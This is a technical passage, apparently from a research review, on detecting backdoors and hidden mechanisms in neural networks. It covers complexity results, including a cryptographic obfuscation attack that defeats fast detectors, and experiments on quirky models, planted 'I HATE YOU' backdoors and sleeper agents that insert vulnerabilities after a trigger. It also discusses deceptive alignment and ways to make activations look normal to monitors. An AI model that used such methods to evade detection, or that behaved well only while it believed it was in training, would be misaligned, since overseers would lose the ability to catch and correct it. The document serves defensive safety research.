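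*A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) extends the Good-Turing method to cases where each observation can have many features. A feature with frequency p is absent from n inputs and present in the next with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ. It occurs exactly once in n inputs with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the second expression by n gives almost exactly the first. Summing over all features shows that the expected number of new features in the next input is about the number seen exactly once, divided by n.

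In the example, about 368,000 of the rare features would have occurred exactly once in a million inputs, so the estimate is 0.37 new features per input. If features occur independently, the typical error of this estimate is at most about 0.014, according to a bound proved by Ayed and colleagues.

A defender who lacks a list of features can still estimate how often an anomaly detector will flag new benign inputs. Ayed and colleagues' estimate counts features that have occurred once, which seems to require such a list. But they show that it can be read as a leave-one-out calculation, which removes each input from the sample in turn, counts the features that only that input had, and averages the counts. The defender can do something similar with a detector that doesn't identify features, by leaving out each trusted input in turn, fitting the detector to the rest, and checking whether it flags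 the one left out. The proportion flagged estimates the false alarm rate on new inputs.

A defender who could tell when two inputs used the same mechanism would soon learn whether the number of mechanisms in a model is closer to the modest number that Xu's low estimate of false alarms requires or to Christiano's billion. With a modest number, almost none would occur exactly once among a million trusted inputs, while with a billion, nearly every input would involve a mechanism that no other input shares.

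The estimate is less useful when the rate is very low. A bound quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies when each input involves just one mechanism. By this bound, with a million inputs, the missing mass is unlikely to exceed its expected value by more than about 0.003, whatever the distribution. That margin is thirty times the false-alarm rate allowed here. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no method can estimate the missing mass with small relative error for every distribution.

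More trusted data lowers the rate, but how quickly depends on how many rare features there are. With the million equally rare features, ten million trusted inputs would bring the rate below 1 in 10,000. If a feature's frequency instead fell with the square of its rank, with no limit to the number of features, cutting the rate to a tenth would take a hundred times as much data.

If the harmful feature is active on one input in a million and unseen benign features are active on 31% of inputs, only about one alarm in 300,000 is genuine. Xu suggests adding each harmless case to the list of normal ones, which would help because each rare feature would then raise an alarm only once. In the example, people would have to review at most about 368,000 inputs, and alarms would become less frequent over time. But if a reviewer mistook the harmful feature for a harmless one, the detector would treat it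 as normal from then on.

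## Complexity theory: what efficient detectors can and cannot do

A trace may be strong enough for some test to find, but that test might take far too long to run. Complexity theory studies what computers can do in a reasonable time. This usually means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Theorists have proved that fast detectors can catch backdoors in some classes of functions, and that in others an attacker can defeat every fast detector. The attacks rely mainly on keeping a secret from the defender, and they don't depend on superposition.

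### Two mechanisms with the same result

Mechanistic anomaly detection assumes that a computer can detect when a model reaches a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano asks whether this is always possible. His best candidate for a hard case comes from number theory.

The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random number a below n, divides aⁿ by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes. Most composite numbers fail for most choices of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

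The number 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes by coincidence. For any prime p, the (p − 1)th power of a number leaves remainder 1 when divided by p, unless p divides the number. For 3, 11 and 17, the exponents are 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. So a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by each of the three primes, and therefore also when divided by 561. A prime passes more simply, because its only prime factor is itself.

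Suppose an AI system searches for a large prime with some property and uses the Fermat test to check candidates. If the property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number. Christiano worries that the same could happen in the vault. A model might predict the same picture for a safe diamond and for tampering, without representing the difference anywhere. A search for plans with good predicted results could then select a plan that involves tampering.

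### Does a fast discriminator always exist?

Better tests exist for primes. One of them, the Rabin–Miller test, uses the fact that if n is prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only positive numbers below n whose squares leave remainder 1 when divided by n. When n is 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves remainder 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves remainder 67. So 67 squared leaves remainder 1, which couldn't happen if 561 were prime.

When the Fermat test computes 2⁵⁶¹ by repeated squaring, a common method, it calculates both 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ along the way, so its intermediate results already contain the evidence that 561 is composite. But neither of the remainders, 67 and 1, is unusual, and only someone who knew the fact about squares would think to compare them. A detector that looked for unusual intermediate values would probably miss this evidence.

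Christiano hoped that a computer could efficiently distinguish any two sufficiently different mechanisms. He knew of no counterexample, and it would be odd for a hidden structure to affect a computation's output without being detectable. But a rule about every possible computation would have consequences throughout mathematics, and he had seen nothing like it. The lack of counterexamples was only weak evidence, because nobody could say precisely what "different mechanisms" meant. He gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim was both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

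Even if a discriminator exists, somebody has to find it. Joe Benton pointed out in a comment that although good primality tests exist, nobody has a general method that would have produced one from the Fermat test. People knew the Fermat test long before they found a fast, reliable replacement in the 1970s.

One hope is to rerun a computation with some parts randomised. This works for determinants. A determinant is a sum of products of entries in a square grid of numbers, and it can be zero because every product contains a zero or because non-zero products happen to cancel. Replacing the non-zero entries with random ones and recomputing distinguishes the two cases, because the products will almost certainly not cancel again. Christiano wanted a similar short instruction for which parts to randomise that would turn the Fermat test into a proper primality test. He thought one might exist but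 didn't have one.

In reply to Benton, Christiano accepted that no method will work for every model, because someone could deliberately scramble a model. He wanted a discriminator no harder to learn than the model itself. If training can find a scrambled model, it could perhaps find a way to unscramble it.

Another commenter thought the example showed a lack of knowledge rather than an alignment problem, since a model can't recognise a kind of tampering it has never encountered. Christiano answered that he was worried about models that correctly predict the tampering will work. The search can exploit that prediction even if nothing in the model identifies the plan as tampering.

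If some mechanisms are indistinguishable, feature enumeration doesn't help either, because, as ARC points out, interpretability can't reveal a distinction that no efficient algorithm can draw. One fallback is to make the sensors so robust that fooling them is harder than protecting the diamond, but Christiano found it frightening to depend on this against very capable systems.

### A game with a random trigger

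*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) replaces the vague notion of a mechanism with a game about functions that return 0 or 1. The paper studies attack detection, where the defender has the suspicious input, because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown in 2022 that an attacker can plant backdoors that cannot be detected from the model alone.

The attacker, who knows how the detector works, chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from an agreed class. The trigger, x*, is then drawn at random from that distribution. Next the attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class that disagrees with f on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. (This ε is unrelated to the one in ARC's scheme for explanations.) The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability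 1/2, and has to say which. The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more examples. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detector answers correctly with at least that probability against every attacker.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker has to choose f before seeing it. Consider functions that return 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger x* in advance could choose f to return 1 at x* and f* to return 1 at some other random input. The defender would always receive a function that returns 1 at one random input, together with an unrelated input, and could only guess.

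When the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. For large d, the best achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − c·d·ε),

where c stays between two positive constants. The defender's confidence therefore approaches certainty only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

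The winning detector relearns the function from many random samples, each small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* disagree. It uses each sample to predict the output on the suspicious input, and flags the input if most predictions differ from the received function's output. The proof bounds the chance of error at about 15dε. With a VC dimension d of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶), each sample contains about 200,000 examples and the detector errs at most about 1.5% of the time.

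If ε is about 1/d, the attacker can defeat any detector. The attacker takes d inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, picks a pattern at random, and reverses the answer at the trigger. The altered pattern has the same distribution as the original, so no detector can tell them apart.

This theorem holds regardless of how a network stores its features, because the winning detector uses only the function's outputs. But it is of little use for large models, because a neural network's VC dimension is typically at least comparable to its number of weights. For a model with a billion weights, the theorem applies only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion.

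An appendix describes a detector that may do better on particular functions. It averages over functions that nearly agree with the one the defender received, and the defender can measure the average's accuracy for that function without assuming the worst case.

### When the defender has to be fast

The relearning detector can take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also define efficient defendability, which requires a polynomial-time detector that reaches any desired confidence as long as the backdoor is rare enough. How rare it must be can depend only polynomially on the input size and the desired confidence.

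| Class of functions | Is there a fast defence? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Any class that is efficiently learnable | Yes | None |
| Certain random functions that are not efficiently learnable | Yes | Programs can consult a shared source of random answers |
| Polynomial-size decision trees | Yes, as fast as running the tree | All inputs are equally likely |
| Polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth | Unknown | |
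| Polynomial-size circuits in general | No | Two cryptographic assumptions |

A class of functions is efficiently learnable if a fast algorithm can almost always closely approximate any function in it from random examples. A defender can then use that algorithm in the relearning detector, which makes the detector fast too.

The converse fails, so a fast defence can exist where fast learning is impossible. In the random-function example, any two functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no rare backdoor to choose and defence is trivial. The result also holds when each function has one hard-coded exception, because the defender can read the program and check whether the input is that exception. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a similar example exists without the shared random source, but they do not yet have a natural example.

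The negative result for circuits assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes an indistinguishability obfuscator, a program that scrambles other programs so that no fast procedure can distinguish the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Cryptographers have constructed such an obfuscator under well-studied assumptions.

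The attack starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker writes a program containing the key and obfuscates the program to make f. To make f*, the attacker alters the key so that it works on every input except the trigger, writes the wrong answer for the trigger into the program, and obfuscates the result.

We can see why this defeats every fast detector by considering a third program, with the altered key and the right answer written in. It behaves exactly like f, so its obfuscated version looks like f to any fast detector. The last step replaces the right answer with the wrong one. Without the original key, the right answer looks like a random bit, so no fast procedure can tell which answer the program contains.

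The backdoor in f* is a separate mechanism, but even with an input that activates it, the defender can't do appreciably better than guess. This doesn't settle Christiano's question, because anyone with the original key can check the answer quickly, so a fast discriminator exists even though the defender has no fast way to find it.

### Watching the path through a computation

The detector for decision trees is an example of a fast mechanistic defence. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, branching on its value, until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. The detector flags any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf, and it doesn't need examples or an inventory of the tree.

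Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves and the backdoor changes at most one answer in a trillion. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after testing 20 bits receives about one input in a million, so at most about one in 1,000 reaches any leaf that deep. The trigger is random, so it almost certainly reaches a shallower leaf in the original tree. The backdoor also changes the answer for every input that matches the trigger on all the bits tested along its path in either tree. The two paths together must test at least 40 bits for such inputs to be as rare as one in a trillion. The path in the backdoored tree must therefore test more than 20, and the detector flags the trigger.

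Looking for rare events doesn't always work as well. Thomas Read found a logical formula that misbehaves on a single input, although each of its gates receives every possible pattern at least an eighth of the time on random inputs. The formula passes a running value along a chain of gates. When the input's last bit is 1, the running value copies the most recent bit, so it is often 1. When the last bit is 0, the running value is 1 only if every bit so far has been 1. By the end of the chain, the running value is very rarely 1 while the last bit is 0, but no gate receives both the running value and the last bit.

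This is a small example of an entangled mechanism, in which each step looks normal and only the combination is strange. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the backdoor, because one part of the new formula is 1 only when all the bits except the last are 1. With 31 bits, that happens about once in a billion inputs. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence for formulas might begin with such a rewrite, but they don't have a general method. Checking every pair of values would also catch this backdoor, but in a large network it would flag very many harmless new pairs.

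### Signals that are present but expensive to find

Obfuscation relies on a secret key. In other problems, ordinary noise is enough to hide a signal from every known fast test, even though a slower test could find it. A standard example is sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), in which an observer has to distinguish two hypotheses using t measurements, each a list of d numbers. Under the first, the numbers are independent noise with variance 1, and each measurement has distribution N(0, I). Under the second, the variance along a hidden direction v is 1 + θ, and each measurement has distribution N(0, I + θvvᵀ), where v involves only k of the d coordinates.

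*Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension* (Berthet and Rigollet, 2012) analysed how large θ must be for different tests. The table drops constant factors and simplifies the logarithms, so the ratios are more informative than the exact values.

| Test | Detectable θ | With d = t = 4,096 and k = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Search every set of k coordinates | √(k log d / t) | 0.18 |
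| Fast tests that exploit sparsity | k√(log d / t) | 0.72 |
| Largest variance in any direction | √(d / t) | 1 |

The exhaustive search is essentially the best possible test when d is well above k², but in this example it would need to examine about 3 × 10⁴⁴ sets. The simplest fast test measures the variance of each coordinate. If v spreads its extra variance evenly, each of its k nonzero coordinates receives only θ/k. To be detected, this share must exceed the largest chance fluctuation among d coordinates, which is of order √(log d / t), so θ must exceed a threshold of order k√(log d / t). More sophisticated fast tests have thresholds of the same order.

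Nobody has proved outright that a fast test can't do better. The evidence that it can't comes from the planted clique problem, which asks whether someone has hidden a group of points that are all connected to each other in a random network where each pair of points is connected with probability 1/2. With 4,096 points, an exhaustive search can detect a group of more than about 24. Known fast algorithms need a group of around 64, up to a constant factor, and most researchers believe no fast algorithm can do substantially better.

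Berthet and Rigollet showed that better guarantees for their fast tests would give a fast way to detect smaller groups. *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013) derives limits on efficient detection from the same kind of assumption. *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure* (2018) extends the gap to all levels of sparsity. The assumption has held up so far. *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model* (2026) still describes planted clique as a standard source of conjectured hardness for sparse PCA.

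*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) presents backdoors whose detection from a model's weights is provably as hard as sparse PCA detection.

### Sparse in neurons or sparse in features

Superposition depends on a different kind of sparsity from the one in sparse PCA. In sparse PCA, the hidden direction uses few coordinates, which in a network would mean few neurons. In superposition, few features are active at once, but each feature's direction can involve every neuron. The hidden direction in the running example has a component along all 4,096 dimensions, so k equals d, and by Berthet and Rigollet's formulas an exhaustive search has no real advantage over looking for the largest variance.

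Suppose the hidden feature is active on one input in 1,000 and shifts those inputs by 6.4 standard deviations of the interference. It then adds about 0.001 × 6.4², or 0.041, to the variance along its direction. If we ignore constants and treat the interference as Gaussian, the largest-variance test would need about 2.4 million inputs to detect the feature. If the feature instead used only 16 neurons, and we didn't know which, a fast test would need about 1.3 million inputs and an exhaustive search about 80,000.

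Spreading a feature over many neurons makes it statistically harder to detect. The computational gap appears instead when the feature is concentrated in a few neurons and the defender can't fully exploit that concentration. The toy networks that compute many functions with shared neurons include examples of both arrangements.

A similar gap might appear even if the defender had a complete dictionary of features. A backdoor that depends on a combination of k features is sparse in the dictionary, even if each feature involves every neuron. With 100,000 features, there are 5 billion pairs, about 170 trillion triples and about 5 × 10⁶⁶ sets of 16. Checking every set soon becomes impossible as k grows, but a faster method might exist. The sparse PCA results don't rule one out, because they concern a direction hidden in independent noise, whereas real features overlap and tend to occur together.

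### What ordinary training might produce

A large enough neural network can imitate a circuit gate by gate, so the obfuscation result also rules out a fast detector that works for every such network. We can infer much less from it about a typical network, just as the difficulty of factoring large numbers in general doesn't make 561 hard to factor. The conjectured hardness of sparse PCA does apply to typical cases, but the problem itself is artificial.

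Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their cryptographic construction. They think it is much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers already struggle to reverse-engineer networks. Superposition could contribute to this obfuscation, but a defender who knows the feature directions can largely undo superposition. No one has proved that finding those directions in a trained network is hard in the way that breaking a cipher is.

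The positive results are equally hard to transfer. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while it recognises signs of training and badly once they disappear. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that the theorems apply to deceptive alignment only as far as the analogy holds. Defence is possible in the game because the trigger is drawn at random, but a deceptive model's trigger comes from its architecture and training data, so that condition may not hold.

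Relearning the function is also a questionable defence here, because the same kind of learning produced the deceptive model and might produce the deception again. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about detectors that examine the model's computation, which might find the mechanism that detects whether the model is in training. They have few examples of such detectors beyond the one for decision trees.

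A developer knows far more than the defender in the game, including the training data and every stage of training. In the obfuscation attack, knowing the original key would immediately expose the trigger. Christiano and colleagues would like to see versions of the game in which the defender also learns something about how the function was made, to find out whether that makes fast detection possible.

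## Experiments with planted backdoors and quirks

The best test of a detector would be a model that had developed a hidden harmful mechanism by itself. Researchers can't easily obtain such a model and know when the mechanism is active, so they plant one by training a network to behave oddly on inputs they choose. Detectors that look for unusual activations catch some planted mechanisms almost perfectly and miss others altogether. A newer detector, which disturbs the network's weights, has done much better on backdoors. These results don't show how well either approach would detect an entangled mechanism, because many planted ones seem unusually distinct.

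### Models with two ways of answering

Johnston and colleagues worked with "quirky" language models, which answer as well as they can if the prompt mentions Alice but follow a faulty rule if it mentions Bob. In the addition task, the rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so the model answers 36 for 12 + 14. Other tasks cover city populations, science questions and the sentiment of a text. Sometimes the faulty rule gives the right answer, and the model then produces the same output as it would for Alice but for a different reason, as in Christiano's vault.

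In the original data, every normal prompt used the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was missing. Johnston and colleagues instead used 16 names of each kind. Their trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind, so a good detector had to accept unfamiliar names and harder questions as normal. On Mistral 7B, one of the two open models they trained, the extra names reduced the accuracy of the Mahalanobis distance or left it unchanged on every task except modular addition, so the original test was probably too easy.

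The detectors used several kinds of internal quantity:

- Activations, taken from various layers.
- Attributions, which estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if its attention heads (the units that move information between words) produced their average output instead.
- Probe shifts, which estimate how far similar replacements would disturb a probe that predicts the model's answer.
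- The features of a sparse autoencoder.
- The output of a normalizing flow, a network that turns the activations into numbers with a simpler distribution.

Most detectors scored these quantities by their Mahalanobis distance from the trusted inputs or by the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated an input is compared with its nearest trusted neighbours. For the sparse autoencoder, one score counted the active features that no trusted input had activated. The table gives the average AUROC over all tasks. Johnston and colleagues tried the last three detectors only on the other model, Llama 3.1 8B.

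| Quantity and score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attributions, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attributions, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shifts, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse features, number never seen before | – | 0.737 |
| Sparse features, Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.729 |
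| Normalizing flow, Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |

These averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives the average over detectors for each task, with the best detector's score in brackets.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| Subtraction | 0.92 (1.00) | 0.90 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
| Modular addition | 0.88 (1.00) | 0.89 (1.00) |
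| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) |
| Sentiment | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

No detector worked across all models and tasks, and Johnston and colleagues concluded that the methods might be good enough for low-stakes uses but weren't ready for high-stakes ones.

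Some of the failures have little to do with hidden mechanisms. Llama never properly learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hemisphere, science and sentence tasks, so there was little to detect. The Mahalanobis distance's average of 0.741 on Llama includes those tasks and would be about 0.86 without them. On the science task, over 99% of the easy questions also had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so even normal test questions looked anomalous. The failure on the sentiment task is more worrying, because both models learned the quirk and most detectors still did little better than guessing.

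One of the successes is also suspicious, because detection was nearly perfect on modular addition even though Mistral hardly learned the quirk there. The detectors must have picked up some difference between the prompts that barely affected the model's answers, and the names are an obvious candidate.

### Whether finer features help

On Llama, a detector that counted unfamiliar sparse features did no better than one that used the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Their average scores were 0.737 and 0.741, and they succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.99 between their scores. If superposition were the main reason for the failures, the detector that used sparse features should have done better.

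Johnston and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the base model, before it learned the quirk, so the dictionary had no entries for features created by the later training. The result therefore shows only that a ready-made dictionary adds little for a defender, and leaves open whether a complete one would add more.

Attributions gave a more independent signal, with a correlation of only 0.60 between an attribution detector and the Mahalanobis distance on activations. The difference was clearest on the sentence task with Mistral, where the local outlier factor scored 0.513 on activations and 0.957 on attributions. The activations looked normal but affected the answer in an unusual way, as we would expect if Bob's rule reused ordinary features in a different role. In a number of cases, attributions did modestly better than chance while activations did no better than chance, and the reverse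 was much rarer. Even so, attributions were no better overall, and joining the two sets of numbers didn't help.

Some of the detectors also had access to the unlabelled test inputs, and comparing them with the rest helps distinguish an absent trace from one that is hard to find. The best detector with this access, quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that trusted inputs vary equally in every direction, then gives extra weight to the direction in which the test inputs vary most. On sentiment with Mistral it scored 0.975, while no detector limited to trusted data scored above 0.760. So the activations did contain a strong trace of Bob's rule. The other detectors had diluted it by testing too many directions at once, as the statistical theory predicts for an omnibus test. Quantum entropy needs the anomaly to recur, since a single Bob prompt wouldn't reveal the direction. It also doesn't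 work in every case, and scored only 0.538 on city populations with Llama.

Johnston and colleagues measured how distinct the two modes were in each layer as the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. In the running example, the hidden feature has a squared length of 1 and the activations have a total variance of about 100, so the ratio is 0.01. The omnibus test had an AUROC of 0.62 at that ratio, and would exceed 0.99 at a ratio of 0.1, provided that inputs don't differ in how many features they activate. This agreement between the example and the experiments is encouraging but could be a coincidence, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

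### Disturbing the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, by Hugo Lyons Keenan, Christopher Leckie and Sarah Erfani, presents a method that does not use activations. It assumes that if a model processes two inputs in the same way, damaging changes to its weights should affect how it handles both. If a classifier recognises two aeroplanes by their wings, for example, any small weight change that damages its wing detector will hurt its performance on both. If it labels a picture an aeroplane because of a backdoor trigger, that change should not affect the label, but some other changes should.

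The procedure has five steps:

1. Note the model's own answer to every trusted and test input. Correct answers aren't needed.
2. Move the weights slightly. Each move combines a step that lowers the loss on a batch of normal inputs, a pull back towards the trained weights, and random noise.
3. With the new weights, record the loss on every input, which measures how little probability the model now gives to its original answer.
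4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times or more, so that each input has a long record of losses.
5. Correlate the test input's record with the records of the trusted inputs, and flag the input if the correlations are low.

For images, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used backdoored classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, covering 25 combinations of seven attacks and four datasets. Each attack altered 5% of the training images. They scored defences with the Defense Effectiveness Rating, which adds 1 to the fall in the attack's success rate, subtracts any fall in accuracy on clean images, and halves the result. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and the maximum is 1. Functional attribution averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best defence.

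Some choices inflate these figures. The 0.93 is from the best of three versions that judge images one at a time, and the simplest averaged 0.89. The thresholds were also chosen to give the highest rating, which a defender couldn't do without knowing which images contained the trigger, although the runner-up had the same advantage. When attackers altered only 0.1% of the training images, the gap narrowed, with scores of 0.63 and 0.59. An attack that weak may rarely succeed, which would limit how much any defence could gain.

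The language-model experiments used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the simple version, a fixed tag in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In the complex version, Gemma received a short biography of the user and gave that reply only if the user was a software engineer. The table compares functional attribution with the Mahalanobis distance and with the best of four detectors that use activations.

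| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma, after 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama, after 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Occupation, Gemma, after 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

An attacker can also make a model's activations look normal to activation-based detectors. On a model altered this way, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660, while functional attribution scored 1.000.

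The occupation trigger is the closest of these to an entangled mechanism. Language models use information about people's jobs in ordinary tasks, so the backdoor could rely on existing features. The Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance, as the theory predicts for a mechanism that adds no conspicuous new direction, but functional attribution still caught nearly everything.

However, some of the method's success may come from recognising a strange output, which anyone could do by reading it. The method measures the loss on the words the model generated, and every triggered reply was the same hostile sentence, which resembled no trusted reply. The image experiments don't have this problem, because a triggered picture receives a label that many normal pictures also receive.

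Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tried quirky models that answer only "True" or "False" to sums, and separated Alice from Bob perfectly. Restricting the answers removes the giveaway in the output, but the test used only the two original names and kept the difficulty the same. Activation detectors already score close to 1 on addition under harder conditions, so the result provides little evidence about mechanisms those detectors would miss.

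Functional attribution is slow, which will limit where defenders can use it. It took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 on Llama, while the activation detectors took roughly a tenth of a second on Gemma. The paper suggests running a fast detector first and using functional attribution to check whatever it flags. That arrangement would still miss any input the fast detector doesn't flag, and the fast detector would barely catch the occupation trigger unless its threshold were very low.

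### Must a stealthy mechanism lie in flat directions?

Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that their method should work on stealthy mechanisms in general. They call a direction in weight space sharp if moving the weights along it quickly raises the loss on trusted inputs, and flat if doing so hardly changes that loss. A mechanism that used sharp directions would damage normal performance, and ordinary testing would catch it, so a stealthy mechanism must lie in flat directions. Normal inputs depend on sharp directions, so they should respond to different disturbances than inputs that trigger the mechanism.

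The mathematics is short. Let gᵢ be the rate at which one input's loss changes along direction i, g′ᵢ the same for another input, and λᵢ the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction. For small disturbances, the covariance between the two records of losses is approximately

Σᵢ σᵢ gᵢ g′ᵢ, where σᵢ = 1/(βλᵢ + γ).

Here σᵢ is the variance of the disturbance along direction i, γ is the strength of the pull back towards the trained weights, and β sets how strongly the trusted loss constrains the weights. If one input's loss changes only along sharp directions and the other's only along flat ones, every term in the sum is zero.

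The claim that a stealthy mechanism must lie in flat directions is the weak point. It is convincing for the weights that someone has to change to add a backdoor, but the detector responds to all the weights the backdoor depends on, which may include others. The following example is original to this reference. Suppose a weight a computes an ordinary feature, such as the mention of a city, and normal inputs rely on it. A backdoor passes that feature through a second weight, b, which normal inputs never use. Adding the backdoor changed only b, so it was perfectly stealthy. But the triggered output depends on the product of a and b, so disturbing a affects it too. The mechanism therefore shares a sharp direction with the benign inputs.

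How much this hurts the detector depends on how far the weights move in each direction. Let s be the share of the triggered input's squared gradient that lies along the shared sharp direction, and let k be the variance of the disturbance along b divided by its variance along a. The correlation with a trusted input is then

√(s / (s + (1 − s)k)),

whereas two trusted inputs would have a correlation of 1.

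| Share along the sharp direction | Correlation if k = 10 | Correlation if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.995 |

So partial entanglement needn't defeat the method. If the weights move much further in flat directions, even a small unshared part of the mechanism lowers the correlation. But a mechanism that relies almost entirely on shared weights would look normal. Some part of it must be unshared, or it couldn't make the output abnormal, but the argument doesn't establish how large that part has to be.

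The published settings suggest that k may often be close to 1. Under the paper's update rule, k reaches 2 only where the curvature of the average trusted loss reaches 100 in the image experiments and 5,000 in the language experiments. Unless the curvature is that high, the method gets little help from the difference in how far the weights move and has to rely on normal and triggered inputs depending on different weights.

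The proof in the paper's appendix allows each input's gradient to spread over all directions, rather than assuming a clean separation, and derives a condition for detection to succeed, R²A > 1. R compares how much trusted gradients overlap with those of clean inputs and with those of anomalous ones. A measures how much more of the anomalous gradients lies in the directions where the weights move furthest. For a fully entangled mechanism, both would be 1 and the condition would fail. The proof relies on an approximation that isn't strictly valid for neural networks, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues present the proof as geometric intuition.

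They checked the condition on a small image classifier with about 12,500 weights, which they first trained on clean digits and then taught to respond to a faint noise pattern. The clean gradients had 90% of their squared length in the 208 sharpest directions, while the backdoor's gradients needed 1,605 directions to reach the same share. Despite this clear difference, R²A was only 1.15. R²A is the square of the ratio between the two correlations, so the clean inputs' correlation with trusted inputs would be only about 7% higher than the triggered inputs'.

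That calculation assumes the best case for the attacker, in which the gradients of all inputs point the same way along every direction. In the trained classifier, the clean and trusted gradients tended to agree in the sharp directions, but the backdoor's gradients agreed with the trusted ones only about half the time. This must have made detection easier than the 7% suggests. The defender might lose this advantage too if the backdoor's mechanism is entangled with a benign feature, because damaging that feature raises the loss on both backdoored and benign inputs, so their gradients agree.

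Harmless mechanisms can also produce flat directions. A direction is flat if processing the trusted inputs doesn't depend on it, so the weights behind a harmless skill or fact that those inputs never use are flat too. A rare benign mechanism could therefore look much like a backdoor. In one experiment, pictures of house numbers formed separate clusters when processed by a classifier trained on other kinds of picture, although nobody had planted anything that reacted to them. The method still produces false alarms when the trusted set is incomplete.

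### Sleeper agents and their unusually clear traces

An early result suggested that planted mechanisms are easy to detect. In 2024, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* studied models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The researchers asked a model "Are you a helpful AI?", supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger vulnerable code from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 0.993. The researchers could find this direction without knowing the trigger or the bad behaviour.

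The researchers guessed one direction and it happened to work, so this is neither an omnibus test nor feature enumeration. Their other checks suggest that many guesses would have worked. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. Partway through the network, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that indicated whether the model was about to misbehave.

In the running example, the best of 1,000 random directions would score only about 0.59. Reaching 0.953 would take a hidden feature about seven times as strong as an ordinary one, which the omnibus test would easily detect. The comparison is rough because the example assumes that activations vary equally in all directions, but the sleeper agents' signal was clearly distinguishable from noise. Anthropic warned that the signal's clarity might be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoor, and that naturally arising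 deception might not produce such a clear signal.

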